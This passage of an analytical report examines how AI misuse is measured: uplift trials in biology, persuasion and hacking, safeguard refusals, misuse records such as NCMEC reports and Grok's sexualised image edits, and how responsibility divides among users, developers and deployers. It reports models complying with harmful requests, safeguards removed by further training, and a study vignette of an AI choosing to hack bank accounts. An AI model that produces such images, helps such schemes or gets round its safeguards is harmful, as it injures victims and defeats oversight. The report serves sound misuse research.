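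Skill at using the models also mattered, though how much is unclear. In Scale AI's trial, models working alone often did better than novices with access to them, scoring 49.2% against 25.3% on one set of molecular biology questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But people who used the models more heavily were no more likely to keep their cells alive, so more practice with the same models might not have helped much.

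More time can help either the group with AI or the group without it. In the laboratory trial, the internet group had eight weeks to learn from videos and their own mistakes, and over half of them eventually kept their cells alive. A two-week trial might have found a larger gap, since the AI group succeeded sooner. In Scale AI's trial, people without AI hardly improved their scores over the hours they had, while people with AI improved on most tests.

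Some earlier trials found no significant effect because they used older models. Gupta and colleagues mention a RAND trial with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, which found no significant difference in how workable the teams' attack plans were.

### Persuasion and hacking

Most trials of persuasion measure the effect on the target, not the skill of the misuser. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. A model arguing for the theory typically raised belief by more than 10 points. A later conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below its starting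 level. These results are only indirect evidence about fraud, because changing someone's opinion isn't the same as getting them to send money.

There is less evidence on how much AI helps people hack. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice working on hacking puzzles with AI help, so it cannot show how the same person would have done without it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes it as unclear how much AI improves performance on security tasks. Developers often test the model alone instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5. This makes more sense as models become able to carry out attacks by themselves, because the user's skill then matters less.

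### What participants said about refusals

In Scale AI's trial, the participants given AI used models with their safeguards in place, and 89.6% of them gave no indication of difficulty getting past those safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. But the percentage comes from an analysis of participants' written responses, and someone who doesn't mention a refusal may still have had one. Many of the questions also looked like ordinary research, which the models may have had no reason to refuse. In RAND's earlier trial, by contrast, people using public versions of the models found refusals a problem.

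Zhang and colleagues also observed that a plausible but wrong answer often hindered people more than a refusal did. After a refusal, the user knows to try something else, while a wrong answer can waste days of work. Deliberately giving wrong answers would be risky for a developer, though, because some honest researchers would receive them too.

The trial could not have measured what the safeguards achieved, however many participants complained about refusals, because nobody used the same models without them. Active Site's trial could not measure this either, because the companies' safety filters were off for everyone and the tasks were harmless.

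### The same model with and without safeguards

None of the trials described so far randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without its safeguards. Two studies partly fit this design.

Amazon retested its model after adding hostile examples to the training data and updating its filter. The new version no longer exceeded the limits for material uplift. Because the company changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Chance may also explain some of the drop, since a result just above a limit will often fall below it in a second test.

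Costello and colleagues come closest to testing a training choice on a large number of people. In one experiment, 1,092 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o from which further training had removed nearly all safeguards. In another, 814 talked to the standard version.

| Model arguing for the conspiracy theory | Tried to persuade | Change in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards trained away | 97% | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) |
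| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85% | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 21% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

The difference between the first two versions was not statistically significant, probably because the standard model already argued for conspiracy theories when told to, so it had hardly any relevant refusals to remove. The comparison was also not randomized, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

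GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people believed it less afterward. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The researchers assigned people to the four models at random, so the models did affect people differently, but comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of a training choice. The instruction to use only accurate claims also works well, but a misuser who writes the instructions would leave it out.

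### A trial that would isolate a training choice

A trial would need at least three groups to measure how refusal training affects what people can do. One group would have only the internet, the second would have the internet and a model with refusal training, and the third would have the internet and the same model without that training. Any outside filter would be off for both models. The difference between the two AI groups would be the effect of the training. Comparing the group that had the refusal-trained model with the internet-only group would show how much uplift remained.

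The main difficulty is choosing the task, because models don't normally refuse to help with harmless tasks, and nobody should run a trial with a dangerous one. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as growing a particular kind of yeast, and then ask novices to grow that yeast. Participants would need enough time to reword their requests. A fourth group could have the refusing model and free access to other models, which would measure how much people switch to another model when one refuses.

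The same design would work for testing data filtering. Rathi and Radford have already trained models with and without medical knowledge, and a trial could compare how well novices answer medical questions with each. However, these models are probably too small to help anyone much.

In Scale AI's trial, success rose from 5% with the internet alone to 17% with the unrestricted model. If refusal training removed half of this gain, a trial measuring the training's effect would have to distinguish 17% from 11%, which takes about 520 people in each group if each person attempts one task. If the training removed the whole gain, about 100 in each group would be enough.

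A trial that scored partial progress would need fewer people. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 175 in each group. Those groups would be more than twice the size of Active Site's, but the trial would still be smaller than many medical trials.

Anthropic already has a suitable pair of models for a related trial. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A trial with this pair would test all of the service's safeguards, not only those added in training. For example, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic launched the first such pair in June, it sent some Fable queries to a weaker model.

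### What newer models have changed

The models in the Active Site and Scale AI trials are now well over a year old. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, had been far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, according to the American radio station WDBO. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants and handle badly written questions better.

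Anthropic's judgement has changed accordingly. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who want to cause harm. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The null result from the summer of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with the best models today.

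More recent exercises offer less rigorous evidence for the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. In the first, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the second. People are often wrong about what they could have done without help, which is why trials have control groups. The graders also scored every report 3 out of 10 or lower for feasibility.

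If a future trial found a large uplift, the risk of harm would probably rise by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

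## What records of real misuse can show

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model, but not how many people try to do harm with one or which model they choose. Evidence on those questions has to come from records of actual misuse, such as a company's list of banned accounts or a police file. A case enters these records only if somebody notices it, and misuse of some models is much easier to notice than misuse of others.

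### Who notices a case

The table lists the main kinds of record and the denominator for each, which is the total needed to turn a count of cases into a rate.

| Record | Who notices the misuse | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports and bans | The company's staff and filters | All the company's accounts or requests, which outsiders seldom know |
| Police and court files | Officers who search a suspect's devices or accounts | All crimes of the same kind, with or without AI |
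| Hotline reports | Mostly companies that scan their own services | Everything the companies scanned |
| Incident databases | Mostly journalists | None |
| Studies of public forums | Outside researchers | All the posts they sampled |

Developers of closed models sometimes publish reports of misuse, as Anthropic has done with hackers who used Claude, or the number of accounts they have banned. Suppose a company bans 400 accounts in the spring and 1,000 in the autumn. Misuse may have more than doubled, or 2,000 accounts may have misused the model in each season while the company's staff went from catching 20% of them to catching 50%.

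Police usually learn about a suspect's use of AI after the crime. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, points out that the information was also available elsewhere on the internet. The police file does not show whether a stricter model would have stopped him.

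Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark of help for terrorists, also tracks real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. The group's director, Adam Hadley, reports in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that by July 2026 the tracker contained more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Some or all of the attacks that caused those deaths might have happened without AI. Hadley warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so the tracker probably misses most of the recent cases.

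Incident databases collect cases mainly from the press. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on child abuse images and image generators that includes IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because one entry may concern a single fake photograph while another, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about 3 million images. The Grok entry's AI-written summary describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the underlying estimate counted sexualised images in general.

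### Why closed and open-weight models turn up in different records

Companies can search the logs of their closed models, but privately run models leave them no such logs, and this difference can badly distort the records of misuse. Suppose criminals use a closed model 1,000 times and an open-weight model 3,000 times. If the company notices 20% of the misuse of its model and police trace 1% of the misuse of the open-weight model, the records will contain 200 cases for the closed model and 30 for the open-weight one. Someone who read only the records would conclude that the closed model was more dangerous.

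Researchers who start from the finished material find nearly the opposite. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. The detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

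Forum studies also miss some misuse. The detector couldn't reliably identify the model when someone had altered only part of a real photograph, so Cui and colleagues left such pictures out of the comparison. The comparison would therefore include few pictures from a closed service that people use mainly to edit photographs. People may also post different material on 4chan from what they keep to themselves or share in private groups.

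The choice of forum can create an apparent trend. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the material showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and they interpret this as a shift towards ordinary victims. Some of the difference must come from where researchers looked. MrDeepfakes, a site at the centre of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. A real shift is plausible because tools are now cheaper and need only one photograph, but these two percentages can't measure its size.

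A model's share of misuse also needs comparing with its share of ordinary use. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for open-weight video models on Civitai, a website where people share models and the images and videos made with them. One of these models, Wan, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that could be linked to a model and 91% of the other videos, so by that measure it was hardly more popular for sexual material. The gap was larger on the discussion site Reddit, where Wan had 40% of the search results in sexual forums and 16% in general ones. Neither comparison separates fake images of real people from other pornography, so Kamachee and colleagues had to assume that a model's share of one is a fair guide to its share of the other.

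### How one company's scan moved a national figure

In the United States, online companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. For months, much of the press described this increase as a surge in AI-made abuse images.

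Most of the increase came from Amazon, which was checking its AI training data against a database of known abuse images and reporting every match. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company could tick it for a newly generated image, a user's failed attempt to generate one, or an old photograph in a training collection. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse images.

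The table breaks down the total for 2025. NCMEC gives most of the figures as minimums, so they don't quite add up to 1.5 million.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from a file and a prompt | 30,000 |
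| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but unclear what | 133,000 |

Reports rose by about 1.43 million between 2024 and 2025, and Amazon's scans account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Allowing for the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division made in 2024 barely changes that share. The best-known count of misuse therefore rose largely because of a precaution against misuse, since scanning training data is a step in data filtering.

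Without the training-data reports, the 2025 total is still about 320,000, nearly five times the full 2024 total. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse images were very low in volume. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* has since counted more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, made or tried to make such images. Some of this growth may again come from companies looking harder or ticking the box more often.

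Companies also miss much of the AI-made material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that sent in reports had labelled only about 11,000 as such. A new law can also change the figures. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it, and NCMEC regards the new number as a more realistic measure of a crime that was already common.

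Researchers can't split any of these figures by training choice. To compare training choices, they have to look for events in which a model, or access to it, changed at a known time.

### Stable Diffusion with and without sexual images

The first versions of Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 with public weights. Their developers had trained them on billions of images from the web, including a lot of pornography. A Stanford researcher later found more than 1,000 known images of child abuse in the same data. Version 1.5 came out that October, and version 2 followed within weeks. The company Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, but people could still download version 1.5, so they could choose between a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

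Many users disliked the filtered version and kept the old one. A year later, Fortune (2023) covered a Stanford report which found that newer versions made harmful images much harder to produce, but that the older version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said "we can't take that back" because so many people had copies on their own computers.

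Child-safety investigators found the same preference among offenders. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American non-profit Thorn, reports that models built on version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making AI abuse images in offenders' dark-web communities two years after that version's release. The model had disappeared from Hugging Face shortly before, but other sites still offered it. Photorealistic AI-made images were only around 1% of the abuse files in the communities Thorn sampled, a share that had hardly changed since *Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 joint report by Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn.

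The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2 also used a different component to interpret prompts, which gave some people another reason to prefer the old model. By then hobbyists had also begun to build tools and altered versions around the first models, and anyone who relied on that work had to keep using those models. The episode shows that filtering a new model has little effect on people who can keep using the old one, but not what would have happened if the developers had filtered the data for version 1.5.

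Thorn itself guesses that this would have had a limited effect. Hobbyists had made the versions that offenders preferred by training the model further on adult pornography, and hobbyists could have done the same to a cleaner model. Wan is some evidence for this. Its developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, yet people have retrained it to make sexual videos, and it accounts for most of those on 4chan. Adult pornography is easy to find, whereas the scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed in *Deep Ignorance* are not, so retraining should undo a filter more easily here than in biology.

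Thorn still considers clean data essential because a model can learn to produce abuse images in two ways. It can learn directly from examples, or it can combine what it has learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. Removing abuse images from the training data addresses only the first. To address the second, a developer has to exclude either pornography or pictures of children as well.

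Kamachee and colleagues draw a stronger contrast between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI released in April 2022. They found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on any scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. OpenAI had filtered its training data, but had also kept the weights private, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. The contrast is good evidence that these measures as a whole worked, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from filtering the data.

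### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network X. In December 2025, xAI let X users ask Grok to edit pictures. According to The Decoder, the flood of sexualised images began on 31 December, after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users found that Grok would also undress women and children in photographs.

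X restricted the feature about nine days later. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that from 9 January Grok told most users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. On 14 January X announced further restrictions, which *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes as intended to stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

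Grok replied in public, so outsiders could count what it made, which is rare with a closed model. Three groups did so: the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that also tested chatbots on planned attacks; the non-profit AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026); and Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

| Dates | Who counted | What they counted | Share of the sample |
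|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | About 50% |
| 29 December to 9 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images | 65% |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | About 3% |

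The Center's 65% corresponds to about 3 million images in 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour. Its estimate that 23,000 of them showed children comes from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The groups counted different things, so the table doesn't show a fall from 65% to 3%. Only the two figures from AI Forensics come from the same group and use the same description. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk, because they have no comparable figure from before the restrictions. They measured what continued afterwards, including 1,526 confirmed cases from 839 users. Nine of those users made a fifth of the requests that Grok carried out. Closing those nine accounts might therefore have prevented many cases, though their owners could have opened new ones.

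The drop from half to under a tenth took about two weeks and came before, or just as, X announced the measures of 14 January. The subscription requirement, or some filter that X had not yet announced, is therefore a more likely explanation than those measures, which received the most attention. But authorities in several countries also opened investigations in the same fortnight, and the news coverage may have frightened some users off. The craze might also have begun to fade anyway.

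Both the trigger and the known remedies were mainly changes to how Grok was deployed. Grok could make adult images well before the wave, since xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" the previous summer, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. In December, anyone on X became able to take a photograph from somebody's post, have Grok alter it and publish the result in a single step. Previously, as Fontana and colleagues describe, a person had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then post it somewhere else.

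Training still played a part, because the model could make these images and complied when people asked. The editing feature may have come with a newly trained model, in which case training also contributed to the timing. There is less sign that the remedy involved training, since requiring a subscription doesn't change a model's weights. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app would still produce full nudity and sexual acts after the images on X had become milder. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from the checks around it.

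The fall on X is therefore good evidence that a deployer can quickly reduce this kind of misuse on its own service. It isn't evidence about refusal training, since nobody is known to have changed that. It also doesn't show how much this misuse fell overall, because users could move to Grok's app, where Bloomberg Law found that making images was still free.

### Difference-in-differences

A before-and-after comparison gives the restrictions credit for everything else that changed at the same time. Economists often deal with this by adding a second group that the measure did not affect. They work out how much each group changed, then subtract one change from the other, which is why they call the method difference-in-differences:

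effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Grok's app could be the comparison group for Grok on X. Nobody appears to have published the necessary counts for the app, so the numbers here are invented.

| | Sexualised images a day before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, with new restrictions | 100,000 | 20,000 | −80,000 |
| Grok's app, without them | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30,000 |

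The daily number of images on X fell by 80,000. It also fell by 30,000 on the app, where no new rule applied, perhaps because people were losing interest. If interest faded equally in both places, it accounts for 30,000 of the drop on X, and the restrictions account for the other 50,000.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can look at whether the two groups changed together beforehand. The method also assumes that the measure doesn't affect the comparison group, which is doubtful for Grok. Suppose people used the app to make 20,000 of the images that X blocked each day. The app's daily total would then be 90,000, a fall of only 10,000, and the calculation would attribute a drop of 70,000 to the restrictions. The restrictions would actually have removed 50,000 images a day from X and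 only 30,000 overall.

A comparison group for Stable Diffusion is hard to find because version 2 became available to every country and forum at once.

### Banning models and closing a site

Two events in the spring of 2025 reduced the supply of tools and finished images. Both give some idea of what users do when one source disappears, though neither changed how any model was trained.

In May, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted more than 34,000 such models that their creators had labelled as celebrities, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that models of real people made up 15% of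 the 221,304 models they surveyed.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new rule. Users had organised to save copies, and according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they soon put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under uninformative names. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, but the ban may have cut use by less than 90%, because users may have saved the most popular models first and put others elsewhere. In early 2026 Cui and colleagues examined the sexual models that people shared on 4chan. Almost all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once. The ban clearly didn't make the models unavailable. It may have made them harder to find and so put off casual users, but we can't tell that from a count of surviving files.

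The other event was the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos. It shut down in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the two events together by measuring activity on three other forums over 48 weeks.

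They used a synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences but more elaborate. For each forum, they took the section for fake or AI-made images and looked for a weighted mixture of the forum's other sexual sections that had followed the same path before the event. They used this mixture to estimate what would have happened without the event. To see whether a gap between the section and its mixture could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, where the event should have had no effect.

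Activity rose instead of falling. One forum had an average of 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of a second forum had 103 more posts a week, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

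Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute this mainly to users moving between sites. Movement from MrDeepfakes can hardly be the whole explanation. They cite 48,734 posts for that site, an average of about 130 a week over its seven years. The first forum alone gained more than five times that number, and its growth started in March, before either event. A British deadline for online safety rules fell that same month, 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April, and Civitai's ban came in May.

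Better tools are another possible cause of the increase. Open-weight video models improved rapidly during 2025, which would increase posts in the sections for AI-made images but not posts of ordinary pornography, the comparison group. The method can't separate that effect from the effect of the law or the closure. The results are therefore weak evidence that the two events caused the increase, though Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes describe them as the cause. They are better evidence that the events did not cause a large, lasting fall in posts on these forums, because growth from another cause would have had to more than offset it.

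## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Suppose the police establish all the facts of a fraud. A man used a letter-writing service to produce a letter that seemed to come from a bank, and a pensioner lost her savings. The service had no checks of its own, and it ran on another company's model, which complied with the request. People who accept these facts could still disagree about who was responsible, because they may be asking different questions. Some may be asking what would have prevented the fraud, others how much each party contributed to it, and others who should pay compensation or go to prison.

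Whether a stricter model would have prevented a fraud is a matter of fact, though often nobody can find out. Who should be held responsible also depends on what each party intended, what it could have foreseen and what the law requires. The size of each party's contribution depends on the method chosen to calculate it, so it is not purely a matter of fact.

### Shares that add up to 300%

The fraud needed a malicious user, a capable model that complied, and a deployer without checks. If any one of them had been missing, the pensioner would have kept her money. The user, the developer and the deployer could each have prevented 100% of the harm, so the preventable shares add up to 300%.

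Epidemiologists have long known that such shares can add up to more than 100%. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman described disease as the result of a "sufficient cause", a set of component causes that together are enough to produce it. Phenylketonuria, for example, damages the brain of a child who has an inherited defect and eats an ordinary diet, which contains the amino acid phenylalanine. A special diet prevents most of the damage and a normal gene would prevent all of it, so most of the damage is due to diet and all of it is due to genes. The fraudster, the model and the unchecked service are likewise three components of one sufficient cause.

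Anyone who wants the shares to add up to 100% has to choose a rule for dividing the harm. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the best-known rule in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation. It treats the parties as joining one at a time. Each party's share is the change that occurs when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Three parties can join in six orders. In this case no harm occurs until the last party joins, and each party is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third.

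Shapley proved that only his rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that two parties get equal shares if adding either one to any group of the others always makes the same difference. Under this condition, a fraudster and a merely careless company each get a third, which is a reasonable measure of how much they contributed but not of how much they are to blame.

The result also depends on which parties are counted, and even knowing all the facts of the fraud would not settle that. The bank might have stopped the fraud by phoning the pensioner before it released the money. If the bank counts as a fourth necessary party, each party's share falls to a quarter. Without the bank, a company that both developed and deployed the model gets half if it counts as one party, but two thirds if its training team and its service team count separately.

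Shapley's rule can divide credit between choices as well as blame between parties. In the earlier invented example, refusal training and private weights together prevented 800 successful attempts. Refusal training prevents 160 if it is added first and 800 if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 480. Keeping the weights private is credited with the other 320. These numbers are a convention for dividing a joint effect, and they don't predict what would happen if the developer dropped one of the two choices.

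### When another model would have done as well

Suppose the service could instead have used an equally good model from a second developer, and that model would also have complied. Neither developer alone could then have prevented the fraud, but any checks the deployer had would have applied to both models.

Four parties can join in 24 orders. A developer's arrival makes a difference only if the user and the deployer are already there and the other developer is not. That happens in two orders for each developer, so each gets 2/24, or one twelfth, of the responsibility. The user and the deployer get five twelfths each.

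| Party | Preventable share, one developer | Shapley share, one developer | Preventable share, two developers | Shapley share, two developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 5/12 |
| Deployer | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 5/12 |
| First developer | 100% | 1/3 | 0% | 1/12 |
| Second developer | – | – | 0% | 1/12 |
| Total | 300% | 1 | 200% | 1 |

The first developer's share has fallen by three quarters although it did exactly the same thing. With *n* interchangeable developers, each gets

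2 / [*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)]

With ten developers, each gets 1/660 of the responsibility. Together they get 1/66, or about 1.5%, even though they could have prevented the fraud by acting together. If they counted as one party, they would get a third.

Real models are seldom perfect substitutes. In the earlier displacement example, a refused attempt had a 30% chance of succeeding with another model. At that rate, the first developer could have prevented 70% of the expected harm, and its Shapley share is about 26%. By either measure, its responsibility depends on how easily criminals can switch models, which nobody has measured well.

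Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. The fraud is a slightly different case, called preemption, because the man used only one of the two models. In Rothman's terms, there are two possible sufficient causes, with the same user and deployer but different models, and only one of them produced the fraud.

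Neither calculation captures the difference between a model that was used and one that wasn't. The Shapley rule assigns a twelfth to a developer whose model nobody used, because it depends only on what each combination of parties could have done. The preventable share assigns nothing to the developer whose model wrote the letter. Most people would say that only the model that was used contributed. That describes what happened, which matters for deciding who should answer for this fraud, but someone deciding how to prevent the next one needs to know about both models.

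### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some writers think responsibility for misuse should not be placed on the model. In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that safety is not a property of AI models. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asks, what they do with it and what defences it meets, and the model has no access to most of this information. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. They thought the belief that safety is a property of models persisted "because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true".

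Their argument fits the fraudulent letter well. It also fits Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the models it tested complied far more often with people who claimed to be doing research, which the models could not check.

A reader of the blog objected that the argument conflates the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety with the claim that they can't affect it. The point about context supports only the first, weaker claim. Whether a curtain catches fire depends on whether somebody holds a match to it, but manufacturers can still make curtains that are hard to burn. Another reader, who teaches law, pointed out that people also misuse aircraft and medicines, yet governments regulate how both are made.

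Data filtering is the best evidence against the stronger claim. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* contained little information about dangerous biology, so they could provide little of it, whatever the user's purpose. Filtering avoids the problem of context by withholding the same facts from everybody, so its disadvantage depends on how many honest people need those facts.

The models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the right abstract, so what they could do depended partly on what the user or deployer gave them. Filtering kept knowledge out of the model, but safety still depended on the model's documents, tools and users as well as the model itself. This will matter more as agents get better at finding documents for themselves.

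Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably made an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the context. Similar reasoning would cover a working recipe for a nerve agent, because very few people could have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for one. The wording of such requests is nearly enough on its own to justify a refusal. Their argument is strongest for requests that honest and dishonest people make in the same words.

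Another objection, from a reader, is that a filter outside the model might have to be about as complex as the model it protects, just as a firewall has to understand the computers behind it to recognise an attack on them. Anthropic's later filters partly avoid this by using the main model's internal activity. A deployer who only rents a model through an API can't normally use that activity, so even a safeguard outside the model may depend on the developer.

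Responsibility also depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. People used a closed Microsoft image model to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, and Princeton Engineering (2024) notes that Microsoft quickly fixed the problem, which nobody could have done for an open model. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety doesn't depend on the weights alone. Developers are still responsible, though, because they decide whether to keep the weights private. As the law teacher remarked, developers would find it convenient if people considered only the model's properties when assigning responsibility.

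### How people assign causation and blame

Members of the public will often decide who answers for a harm, as jurors or as voters, and researchers have begun to test how they divide responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

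One experiment varied how much the user decided. The table gives the average ratings, with the user first and the AI second.

| Story | Caused the losses | Deserves blame | Likelihood of the losses without that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 and 62 | 87 and 47 | 24 and 22 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 and 80 | 50 and 74 | 41 and 19 |
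| The AI chooses both the aim and the method | 48 and 78 | 49 and 73 | 48 and 29 |

Only the top row describes misuse. Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI. They evidently didn't assign blame according to what would have prevented the harm. They also didn't divide causation into shares totaling 100%, which they weren't asked to do, since their two ratings for it add up to 144.

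When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants again rated the person as the greater cause. People seem more willing to hold a human responsible than an AI system, at least when both know about the crime.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In the misuse version, the company had found in testing that its AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer at about 78 for causing the losses, not significantly below the user. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In a version where the user asked only for money, the company had skipped the tests, and participants judged it about as harshly.

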